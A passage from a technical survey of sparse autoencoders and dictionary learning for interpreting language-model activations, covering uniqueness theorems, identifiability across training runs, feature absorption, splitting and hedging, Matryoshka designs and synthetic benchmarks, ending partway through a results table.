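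They also gave an efficient algorithm, which finds weights w that minimize the sum of the combined row's absolute values, subject to w·r = 1 for some data point r. For the four points and r = (2, 0), it minimizes 6|w₁| + 4|w₂| subject to 2w₁ = 1. The solution is w = (½, 0), which gives the row (1, 2, 0, 0), the strengths of the horizontal feature up to scale. Spielman and colleagues proved that the algorithm works when the number of active atoms per activation is at most on the order of √n, and that methods of this type fail slightly above that level. Their theorem doesn't cover superposition because it assumes only n atoms.

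Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, do cover overcomplete dictionaries. They assume that the true dictionary's spark exceeds 2k, that there is no noise, and that the data include enough examples of every possible set of k atoms. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs these data exactly with k active atoms per example must then be the true one, apart from order and scale, whichever algorithm found it.

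The proof is short for k = 1. Given one activation along each true atom, the other dictionary must reconstruct each activation with a single atom, so every true atom is parallel to an atom in that dictionary. Two true atoms can't be parallel to the same atom, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. For larger k, each set of k true atoms spans a k-dimensional subspace, and with enough examples the other dictionary must contain a set of k atoms that spans the same subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then determine the individual atoms.

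One version of the theorem assumes k + 1 random examples of every set of k atoms. For 10 atoms and k = 2, this is 135 activations, but for 4,096 atoms and k = 40, it is more than 10⁹⁸. Fewer may well be enough, but this theorem can't guarantee uniqueness for a realistic sparse autoencoder.

Hillar and Sommer also give an example in which the codes are more informative than the atoms. They multiplied patches of natural images by a random matrix that halved the number of dimensions, then applied sparse coding to the result. The learned atoms looked random, but correlating the codes with the original patches revealed the familiar edge patterns, because the compression had preserved the codes.

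*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) allows for noise and some outliers, and analyzes the ℓ1-penalized objective that Mairal and colleagues' algorithm minimizes. It reaches a weaker conclusion, that the objective very probably has a local minimum close to the true dictionary. It doesn't show that this minimum is the best one or that training will reach it.

Their main condition is that cumulative coherence, the largest sum of one atom's absolute inner products with k others, is at most 1/4. The three atoms fail this condition even at k = 1, and no dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions can satisfy it for k above 7. The theorem also requires on the order of nm³ activations, or about 5 × 10¹³ for such a dictionary, ignoring constants.

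These theorems assume that we know how many atoms to look for, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) drops this assumption. Its theorem identifies the smallest set of features that fits the data, if each activation contains few features and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

The uniqueness theorems for dictionary learning assume a hard sparsity limit or a penalty on the codes. A ReLU autoencoder trained without an ℓ1 penalty has neither, so minimizing its reconstruction error may not determine a unique dictionary.

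Suppose four features point along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2, (−1, 1)/√2, (−1, −1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and only one is active at a time. An autoencoder with these four directions as its atoms reconstructs the data perfectly. An autoencoder with the atoms (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) also does, if its encoder weights equal its atoms. But each of these atoms is 45 degrees from the two nearest features and responds to both.

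The correct atoms need only one active coefficient, while the wrong atoms need two, so TopK with k = 1 would rule out the wrong dictionary. An ℓ1 penalty would too, because the absolute values of the wrong coefficients sum to √2 times as much. TopK with k = 2 would allow either dictionary.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that non-uniqueness is a general problem. They leave out biases and approximate the error by treating features as if they occurred one at a time. This approximate error is zero whenever the autoencoder reconstructs the direction of each feature when it occurs alone, and many different dictionaries can do this. In one of their four-feature experiments, the error was close to zero but none of the learned directions matched a feature.

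In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion for very rare features. They study autoencoders whose encoder weights equal their atoms, with no biases and no ℓ1 penalty. They claim that the true directions are the only optimal dictionary if there are as many atoms as features and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. This claim is false for ReLU, because the diagonal features meet these conditions and the horizontal and vertical atoms also have zero error.

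They also argue that autoencoders usually fail to recover features that are less rare. In one example, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Even with the correct atoms, the ReLU encoder returns the code (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this failure is unavoidable, because the three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. But a search could have found the code (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the activation exactly.

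Training can also stop at a bad solution. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, one atom halfway between them that responds to both, and a second atom that is never active. To first order, small changes to only the encoder or only the decoder don't reduce the error, although two correct atoms would eliminate it.

TopK did much better in experiments than these examples might suggest. On artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, it recovered 84.9% of the features with a similarity above 0.95, while ReLU and JumpReLU recovered none at that threshold. About ten features were active at a time, so the data lie outside the range where Tang and colleagues justify their approximation. When they fixed some atoms at known feature directions, which researchers rarely have, TopK's recovery of the remaining features rose only slightly, to 87.6%.

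### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Nelson and colleagues ask whether independent training runs agree, which they can test. They call an autoencoder near-identifiable if such runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign.

They first prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Their construction works for any k from 2 upward, and a simple case has the atoms

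(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5.

With k = 2 and coefficients of either sign, the first pair of atoms can reconstruct any point in the plane, and so can the last pair. The point (1, 1) has coefficients of 1 and 1 with the first pair, or about 0.75 and 0.75 with the last. Two runs could learn this dictionary and have the same error, yet use no atoms in common. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, not that training tends to find them.

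The restricted isometry property would rule them out, but checking it for every possible set of atoms is infeasible. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for sets formed by combining the active atoms of any two activations. The dictionary must roughly preserve the length of every code that uses only atoms from one such set. If only one of the three atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ is ever active at a time, the combined sets are pairs, and the condition holds with δ = 0.6. If d₁ and d₂ are sometimes active together, and so are d₂ and d₃, a combined set contains all three atoms and the condition fails.

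Their main theorem states that two autoencoders must nearly agree if:

- both satisfy this approximate isometry condition;
- both reconstruct every activation with a sufficiently small error;
- for every atom, the data contain two active sets that have only that atom in common;
- the coefficients within each active set vary in all k directions;
- the activations have limited length.

The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's. Each active set spans a flat k-dimensional piece of activation space. If both autoencoders are accurate, each piece of one must lie close to a piece of the other. Two pieces that share only one atom meet along that atom's line, so both autoencoders must have an atom near that line. As the reconstruction error approaches zero, so do the differences between the two autoencoders' atoms and between their codes.

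After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help write the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. The proof needs k varied examples that share an active set in both autoencoders, but they had required this in only one. They strengthened the assumption and kept the conclusion.

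However, for activations of length 1 and k = 40, as in the paper's experiments, the theorem requires a squared error below about 0.00005 on every activation, even if the atoms in each combined set are perpendicular. The lowest average error in the paper's language model experiments was 0.148. The theorem therefore gives a possible reason for autoencoders to agree, but it doesn't guarantee that these ones do.

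### What the changes achieved

Nelson and colleagues changed a TopK autoencoder in three ways. They kept the k entries with the largest absolute values, so coefficients could be negative. They also added a penalty that encourages the approximate isometry condition and replaced the one-layer encoder with five steps of a learned iterative method similar to LISTA.

They tested the changes on artificial data and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, always with 768 dimensions, 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The artificial data came from 4,096 random directions. To compare two runs, they paired the atoms and calculated the average absolute cosine similarity within pairs. They also measured code overlap, the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

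| Autoencoder | Artificial: error | Artificial: code overlap | Artificial: atom similarity | Pythia: error | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: atom similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With isometry penalty added | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
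| With five-step encoder added | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

On the artificial data, the complete version was almost perfectly stable. Much of the improvement in the atoms came from allowing negative coefficients. This is partly a result of the test data, in which the true coefficients were negative half the time. Ordinary TopK would therefore have needed separate atoms for each direction and its opposite, or 8,192 in total.

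The encoder was the main obstacle to stable codes. When it allowed negative coefficients but had only one layer, the runs learned similar dictionaries, but their codes overlapped by 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues applied orthogonal matching pursuit to the same dictionaries, the overlap was 0.914. The five-step encoder closed this gap. The isometry penalty made no difference here, but it raised atom similarity from 0.804 to 0.843 on a harder dataset whose true directions were clustered.

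On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the lowest error, but it also had the lowest atom similarity between runs and the lowest code overlap, slightly below ordinary TopK on both. Its coefficients, however, differed less between runs than TopK's. The versions with more similar atoms had higher errors than TopK. The image network DINOv2 showed the same trade-off between error and atom similarity.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the five-step encoder is difficult to optimize. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations have no exact code with 40 atoms. The artificial data did have one, so a better encoder could get closer to a single correct code. If many codes are about equally good, a more flexible encoder may just have more ways to reach a low error.

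On Pythia, the isometry penalty lowered the overlap of the autoencoders' own codes but raised the overlap of codes from orthogonal matching pursuit from 0.398 to 0.472. It also improved the average measure of isometry from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the average of about 0.10 for random directions. But this measure averages over sets of 80 atoms, and a complete dependency in such a set would add only about 0.01, so a good average doesn't rule out ambiguous codes.

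### Why agreement isn't enough

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for interpretability. If a method always found all the true features, its runs would agree. So if two runs disagree, at least one has missed some of them, although two small dictionaries could each contain a different subset of the true features.

Runs can also agree on the wrong atoms, as PCA's do on the four points. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions. The atoms of ordinary TopK autoencoders had an average similarity of 0.572 between runs, but only 0.479 to the true features. If the runs had made independent errors, the similarity between them would have been about 0.479², or 0.23. A version that also forces the atoms into a fixed order scored 0.814 against the true features and 0.664 between runs, close to the 0.814², or 0.66, expected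 from independent errors.

The three atoms give an extreme case. Suppose the true features are d₂ and d₃, and they are always active together with equal strength. Every activation then lies along d₁. A method that needs only one atom to reconstruct the data perfectly will find d₁ in every run, and more runs will not show that d₁ is the sum of two features.

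## Which features the sparsity penalty merges, splits or omits

A sparsity penalty can merge features that the network represents separately. The simplest case is a feature that occurs only with a more general one. Suppose a network represents "dog" along (1, 0) and "labrador" along (0, 1). Every labrador is a dog, so the activation for a labrador is (1, 1), while the activation for any other dog is (1, 0).

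With one atom per feature, rebuilding a labrador takes two coefficients of 1, totaling 2. A dictionary with the atom (1, 0) and the merged atom (1, 1)/√2 needs only one coefficient, √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild all the data perfectly and give other dogs a coefficient of 1, so the ℓ1 penalty is lower with the merged atom. TopK doesn't penalize the size of the coefficients, but the merged atom uses one of the k entries instead of two, leaving the other for a different feature.

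A stronger encoder wouldn't prevent this, because one layer can already compute the merged code exactly. The score x₁ − x₂ is 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors, and the score √2x₂ is 0 for other dogs and √2 for labradors.

### Splitting and absorption

In the merged dictionary, the first atom looks like a "dog" atom but is inactive for labradors. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific atom has absorbed the direction of the general one. They prove that absorption lowers the ℓ1 loss. In their proof the merged atom can grow longer, so the loss for a labrador falls from 2 to 1, but with atoms of length 1 it still falls to √2. If the second atom points along (δ, 1), this loss is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which decreases steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, so gradient training can reach the merged dictionary without the loss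 rising along the way.

Feature splitting replaces a general atom with more specific ones. Suppose "dog", "labrador" and "poodle" each have their own direction, in that order, and every dog in the data is either a labrador or a poodle. The atoms (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, 1)/√2 can then reconstruct each dog with one coefficient, so the dictionary has no atom for "dog". Bricken and colleagues found that an atom for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split in larger dictionaries into atoms for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII text. Dorrell points out that such a split isn't evidence that the network lacks the general feature, because the objective would split it whether or not the network has that feature.

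Chanin and colleagues used spelling, where the right answer is known, to look for absorption in language models. They trained linear probes (simple supervised classifiers) to read a word's first letter from the activations of Gemma-2-2B. They then compared each probe with the most similar atom in hundreds of published autoencoders, none of which matched the probes' accuracy.

One atom seemed to stand for "starts with S" but was inactive on the word "short". A second atom, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its cosine similarity to the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first atom's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction. Removing this atom had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect disappeared once the probe's direction was removed from the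 atom. The model was therefore using the absorbed direction, which someone looking only at the "starts with S" atom would have missed.

Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser codes. It also occurred in ℓ1 and TopK autoencoders trained on other models. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the general atom is completely inactive and a single other atom replaces it.

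Absorption can also be partial. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the specific feature occur without the general one 5% of the time. When both were present, the general atom's coefficient fell from 1 to 0.67 rather than to 0.

### Which features can keep separate atoms

Dorrell derives a more general condition from the ℓ1 objective with a free offset and no restriction on the encoder. Divide each atom's coefficients by their average over the data, so that

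u_l = z_l / average(z_l).

Now take an atom j and consider only the inputs on which it is inactive. If the dictionary is optimal, some weighted average of the vectors u on these inputs must satisfy

average u_l = 1 − d_j·d_l for every atom l,

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the vectors. For a single pair of atoms, the condition says that 1 − d_j·d_l must lie between the smallest and largest values of u_l that occur while atom j is inactive.

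The condition comes from checking whether a small change to the codes would lower the loss. For example, we could subtract a little of the labrador coefficient from the dog coefficient and tilt the labrador atom to compensate. If labradors are always dogs, this never makes the dog coefficient negative, so the loss falls. If the second feature sometimes occurs without the first, the subtraction would make the first feature's coefficient negative on those inputs. Preventing this would require raising that coefficient on every input, which would increase the loss by more than the subtraction reduces it.

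Three cases show what this allows:

- Independent features pass if they are sparse. While one is inactive, the other still takes its full range of values.
- Mutually exclusive categories, such as "labrador" and "poodle", pass if their atoms are perpendicular and some inputs belong to no category. If the categories other than any given one together cover at most half of the inputs, they pass at any angle.
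- A strict hierarchy fails. While "dog" is inactive, "labrador" is always inactive too, so u is 0. The condition then requires d_j·d_l = 1, which would make the two atoms identical.

The condition depends mainly on whether one feature ever occurs without the other, and strongly correlated features can satisfy it. But it applies to the angles between learned atoms, and if the features are correlated and the penalty is noticeable, the atoms can point in slightly different directions from the features.

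The points (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 3) fail for a different reason. At least one of the two features is active at every point, so a free offset can replace part of their coefficients. Moving the offset from zero to (0, 0.2) and tilting the horizontal atom slightly downward, to (1, −0.1), reduces the sum of the coefficients from 10 to 9.83 while still reconstructing every point exactly. The ℓ1 criterion recovered both features earlier only because the offset was fixed at zero. Adding enough inputs with neither feature would remove the problem.

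### The test on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on a published ReLU autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using text from the autoencoder's training dataset, OpenWebText. About 3,700 atoms were active on more than 0.5% of tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations.

The pairwise test is easy to pass. For an atom active on 0.5% of tokens, u is typically around 200 when the atom is active, while a pair of perpendicular atoms needs a value of only 1 to pass. A pair therefore usually passes if the second atom is active without the first on even one token. In practice, the test detects little besides strict hierarchies. Passing also doesn't show that GPT-2 has no hierarchical features, because an optimal dictionary would already have merged them.

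The test is more useful for detecting when an autoencoder doesn't suit the data. When Dorrell applied the same autoencoder to other layers, 146 pairs violated the condition at layer 4 and 22 at layer 6. No pairs violated it at layers 7 and 9, and 3 did at layer 10, where the reconstruction was worse than using the mean.

French and German text and computer code also produced violations. One atom responds to foreign words in English text, so it is active almost everywhere in French Wikipedia. When an atom for words like "as" is active on OpenWebText, the foreign-word atom is almost always inactive, but in French the "as" atom is active only when the foreign-word atom is too. The two atoms therefore form a hierarchy that didn't exist in the training data, and a dictionary trained on French would probably split these features between atoms differently.

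### A two-sided variable becomes two opposite atoms

Some variables, such as a word's position in its sentence, are relevant to almost every token. If coefficients can't be negative, a single atom can represent such a variable in only one direction from the offset.

Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. With the offset at 0, one atom is enough, and its coefficients add up to 10. With the offset at 2, the values below 2 need a second atom pointing the opposite way, but the coefficients add up to only 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6. The median is the best offset because it minimizes the sum of distances to the values. If the values are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4, the median is 0 and one atom is enough. So Dorrell finds that, in the limit of a small penalty, a variable needs one atom if it is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite atoms otherwise. More atoms don't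 lower the loss, even if some of the values form a separate cluster far from the rest.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some atoms in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 were active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which seems odd for a sparse code. Many of these atoms had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder weights. To test whether training had produced the frequently active atoms by accident, they removed the atoms' directions from layer 25 of Gemma and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Very few frequently active atoms appeared. Removing the directions of an equal number of less active atoms didn't have this effect.

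These atoms therefore reflect something in the activations. Some tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph, and one pair affected the model's uncertainty about the next word. But each pair is better read as one variable that can be positive or negative than as two features. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear when the code allows negative coefficients. The median argument applies only loosely to Sun and colleagues' autoencoders, which used JumpReLU and TopK instead of an ℓ1 penalty, but their coefficients also had to be non-negative.

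### With enough atoms, every direction gets its own

The sparsity penalty can also merge two independent features into an extra atom if the dictionary has room for one. "Red" and "triangle" each occur alone, so neither can absorb the other. But a third atom for "red triangle" reduces the penalty for that combination from 2 to √2. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*.

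The same argument applies to every combination of features. By the triangle inequality, the coefficients of atoms of length 1 add up to at least ‖x̂ − b‖, the distance from the offset to the reconstruction. They add up to exactly that distance only if all the active atoms point in the same direction. The cheapest code for any reconstruction therefore has one active atom, pointing straight from the offset to the reconstruction. The loss for an activation x is then at least

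‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖x̂ − b‖,

which is smallest when x̂ lies on the line from b to x, at a distance λ short of x. If x is within λ of the offset, the best code is zero.

A dictionary can reach this minimum for all the data at once if it has one atom for each ray from the offset that contains activations further than λ away. This is gain-shape quantization measured from the offset, so an ℓ1 dictionary with enough atoms sorts activations by direction instead of decomposing them. Dorrell also finds the best offset, which becomes the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) as λ approaches zero.

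Two real activations almost never lie on exactly the same ray, so the limit is close to one atom per activation. Practical dictionaries are far smaller, but the result explains why splitting has no natural end as dictionaries grow. Bussmann and colleagues cite a consistent finding by Leask and colleagues. When the number of atoms doubled, only about a third of the atoms in the larger dictionary represented new concepts, and the rest represented concepts similar to the old ones more sparsely.

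The proof doesn't apply to TopK. With k = 2, the four atoms along the axes reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, so adding more atoms can't reduce the loss. Merging lowers TopK's error only on inputs that take more than k atoms to reconstruct exactly.

### Too few atoms: hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different kind of mixing. Suppose 10% of inputs are labradors, 30% are other dogs and 60% are neither, and the dictionary has one atom and a zero offset. The atom (1, 0) matches "dog" exactly but misses the labrador part, for an average squared error of 0.1. The best atom is tilted about 17 degrees toward "labrador" and has an error of 0.07.

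Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this hedging. Unlike absorption, which results from the sparsity penalty, hedging results from the reconstruction loss. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here because the leaning atom is active on the same 40% of inputs as the correct one. Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy. If two features occur together less often than chance would predict and only one has an atom, that atom acquires a negative component of the other. If the features are independent, the atom stays correct, but the offset includes part of the missing feature.

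Dorrell's condition for missing features agrees with this. Let f be the direction of a missing feature, and let s be its strength minus the mean strength. An optimal dictionary can leave the feature out only if, for every atom j, −d_j·f lies within the range of values that (λ/σ²)s takes while atom j is inactive, where σ² is the variance of s. An independent feature varies on both sides of its mean while the atom is inactive, so the range includes zero and the atom can be perpendicular to f. If the missing feature is "labrador", it is never present while "dog" is inactive, so the range is a single negative number and the dog atom must point partly toward "labrador".

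To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders, added 64 atoms and continued training. An old atom that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own atom. They measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, this movement was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 atoms or fewer than for larger ones, but even at 65,536 atoms it was not zero. In one case, a new atom responded to style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new atom's direction responded to the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets.

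So neither a larger nor a smaller dictionary is safe, because adding atoms reduces hedging but encourages absorption.

### Too few active entries

A dictionary with the right number of atoms can still mix features if k, the average number of atoms active per input, is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 perpendicular features with correlated activity, about 11 of them active at a time. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with different values of k. At k = 11, the autoencoder recovered every feature. At k = 18 it still learned many of them correctly, but at k = 5 every atom was a mixture of features.

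At 5 active atoms, the true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88 and the learned mixtures had 2.73. The true atoms are perpendicular, so a stronger encoder wouldn't have closed the gap. The mixtures do better because an atom that includes a little of the features it usually occurs with can partly rebuild those features when they don't get an active atom. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when fewer atoms are active than the true number, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum. In a smaller experiment, they started from the true dictionary with an average of 1.8 active atoms instead of the true 2, and training moved away from it.

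Starting with k too high and lowering it to 11 during training worked, but starting at 2 and raising it to 11 left many atoms wrong.

The true number of active features in a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, which should rise when many atoms contain parts of the same features. In their toy model, this similarity was lowest at the correct number. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active atoms, and small groups of atoms classified text best at roughly the same number. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active atoms, so they conclude that most use too few.

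That conclusion seems plausible but not settled. The similarity curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, and the first-letter tests on Gemma gave the best results at only 25 to 100 active atoms. The same k may also be too high for some atoms and too low for others, so there might be no single correct value.

### Variation spread over many dimensions

A sparse code can also lose information even when the dictionary is perfect. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text often contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", but varies in many other ways. They model the activation as a fixed component along one atom plus random variation spread evenly over r other atoms, where all the atoms are perpendicular to each other.

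The best ℓ1 code applies soft thresholding to each coefficient separately. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, the variation has an average squared length of 1, r is 100 and the threshold is 0.25. The cue's coefficient falls to 0.75. The variation is as large in total as the cue, but it is spread over 100 coefficients that are typically only about 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero and the code keeps about 0.2% of the variation's squared length. Ma and colleagues prove that this share falls exponentially as r grows, and they give a similar theorem for TopK.

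They then tested atoms that earlier methods would label as reasoning features because they were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of these atoms. For the remaining atoms they examined, a language model found ordinary text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None met all of their criteria for a reasoning feature.

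The criteria are strict, and the experiments don't show that thresholding caused the failures. The models might not represent reasoning as a single feature, in which case no dictionary could find one. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the tests, which is a fair way to read it.

### Dictionaries with several levels

Hierarchies are common in language, so researchers have changed the training objective to keep general features intact. Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. They order the atoms and choose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m. The first m₁ atoms must rebuild each activation as well as they can on their own, then the first m₂, and so on. The loss is the sum of these squared errors:

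Σᵢ ‖x − (b + z₁d₁ + … + z_{mᵢ}d_{mᵢ})‖².

In the dog example, let the first level contain only the dog atom. If "labrador" absorbs "dog", the first level rebuilds labradors as zero, and its average error is 0.2. If the dog atom stays active for labradors, the average error is 0.1, so the new loss discourages absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 atoms, one atom was active on female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 atoms, the corresponding atom was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own atom. On artificial data with a tree of features, the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the features almost exactly, while an ordinary one showed absorption. On Gemma-2-2B with 40 active atoms, the Matryoshka autoencoder showed much less absorption, did better at classifying text and removing chosen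 concepts, and left only slightly more variance unexplained. Its results on such tasks often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, whereas those of other designs got worse.

However, the first level is effectively a very small autoencoder, so it hedges. In the dog example, its error falls further, from 0.1 to 0.07, if its atom leans toward "labrador". In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues say that Matryoshka autoencoders trade absorption for hedging. Because the two effects push the general atom's encoder weights in opposite directions, the researchers suggest giving the smaller levels less weight. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the first level almost canceled the two effects. On Gemma-2-2B, weighting each level 0.75 times as much as the next larger one gave better results than either the standard Matryoshka or an ordinary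 autoencoder on several measures, though not all. Chanin and colleagues also show that one weight can't always balance every group of features, and they suggest learning a separate weight for each atom.

The matching-pursuit encoder that *From Flat to Hierarchical* tested on hierarchical features also leaves the reason to merge in place, because a merged "labrador" atom still saves a step when the number of steps is fixed.

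## Whether good reconstruction shows that true features were found

Anyone who reads an autoencoder's atoms as the features of a network relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Each activation is a sparse sum of feature directions.
2. Only one dictionary decomposes the activations in this way.
3. Training finds that dictionary.

If all three premises are true, the learned atoms are the network's features. The usual evidence for this is a low reconstruction error with few active atoms, but that can occur even when any one of the premises is false. In earlier examples, four atoms along the axes perfectly reconstructed a circle. They also perfectly reconstructed four diagonal features, even though no atom matched any of them.

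A high reconstruction error is more informative than a low one. An autoencoder with every true feature and the right codes would leave only noise unexplained, so a high error means that the atoms or the codes are wrong, or that the activations aren't sparse sums of features.

Other evidence tests the premises more directly. Klindt and colleagues added the activations for two pictures, and their results support the idea that activations are sums of features. The circles formed by weekdays and months are evidence against giving every feature a single direction. The uniqueness theorems apply to idealized data, and the one by Nelson and colleagues requires a far lower error than real autoencoders reach. Repeated training runs test uniqueness and training together, because runs can disagree either when several dictionaries fit or when training misses the right one. Researchers can test training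 alone by building synthetic data for which the other two premises hold.

### Equal reconstruction, unequal recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. By the spark condition, random directions in 100 dimensions almost surely make every code with up to 50 active features unique. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of atoms and the correct average number of active atoms.

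In the easier version, all features were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them, and the other three types failed in training.

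In the more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in 100. All four types of autoencoder now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Explained variance therefore didn't show that one autoencoder had about five times as many correct atoms as another.

Almost all the features the autoencoders found were among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the reconstruction loss because the feature appears so seldom. The rarest half of the features contribute less than 1% of the variance, so a dictionary could omit all 1,600 of them and still explain over 99%.

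But missing rare features can't explain why the autoencoders recovered only 71% of the variance. If the 43% of features that TopK found are the most common ones, they account for nearly 99% of the variance, so most of its remaining error must come from its codes. Reconstruction error combines mistakes in the dictionary and the encoder, so two autoencoders can have the same error for different reasons.

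### Correlated features and a stronger encoder

The features in this test were independent, which is unlikely to be true of features in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and their frequencies are again very unequal. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general one. Others are correlated.

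The standard dictionary for this benchmark has 4,096 atoms, because a real language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has atoms. To score a dictionary, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each atom to its closest feature and measured how well the atom's activity predicted the feature's. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, even though it reconstructed poorly. Supervised linear classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

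A linear classifier detects a feature by checking whether a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. A one-layer ReLU or JumpReLU encoder determines whether an atom is active in the same way, so it could detect the features about as well as the classifiers, although it might still get their strengths wrong. Training doesn't find the weights needed for this, because the autoencoder learns only from reconstruction, while the classifiers learn from labels. The reconstruction loss also encourages hedging, because the autoencoder has only a quarter as many atoms as there are features.

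Matching pursuit showed the opposite pattern to Matryoshka, with the best reconstruction but poor features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the feature directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more variance even though its atoms matched the features less well, while the other autoencoders explained less variance.

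A likely reason is that in a more crowded space, its search can more easily find an atom that fits the remaining error, even if the corresponding feature was inactive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple encoders have been hard to beat. But their result concerns one greedy method, and O'Neill and colleagues found that adding a hidden layer to the encoder improved reconstruction and interpretability on GPT-2.

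### Random baselines on a real model

Nobody can count the correct atoms in a real language model, so researchers use indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder does on these tests if training can't choose its atoms freely. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions, and dictionaries of 73,728 atoms. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

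- The atoms stay fixed at random directions, and only the encoder and offset learn.
- The atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.
- The encoder weights stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

Probing tests whether one atom, or a group of five, can identify a property of a text, such as its language or topic. Causal editing replaces part of the code for one city with the code for another. It should make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing which language it thinks Parisians speak. These are the average scores for BatchTopK with about 160 active atoms:

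| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Atoms near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
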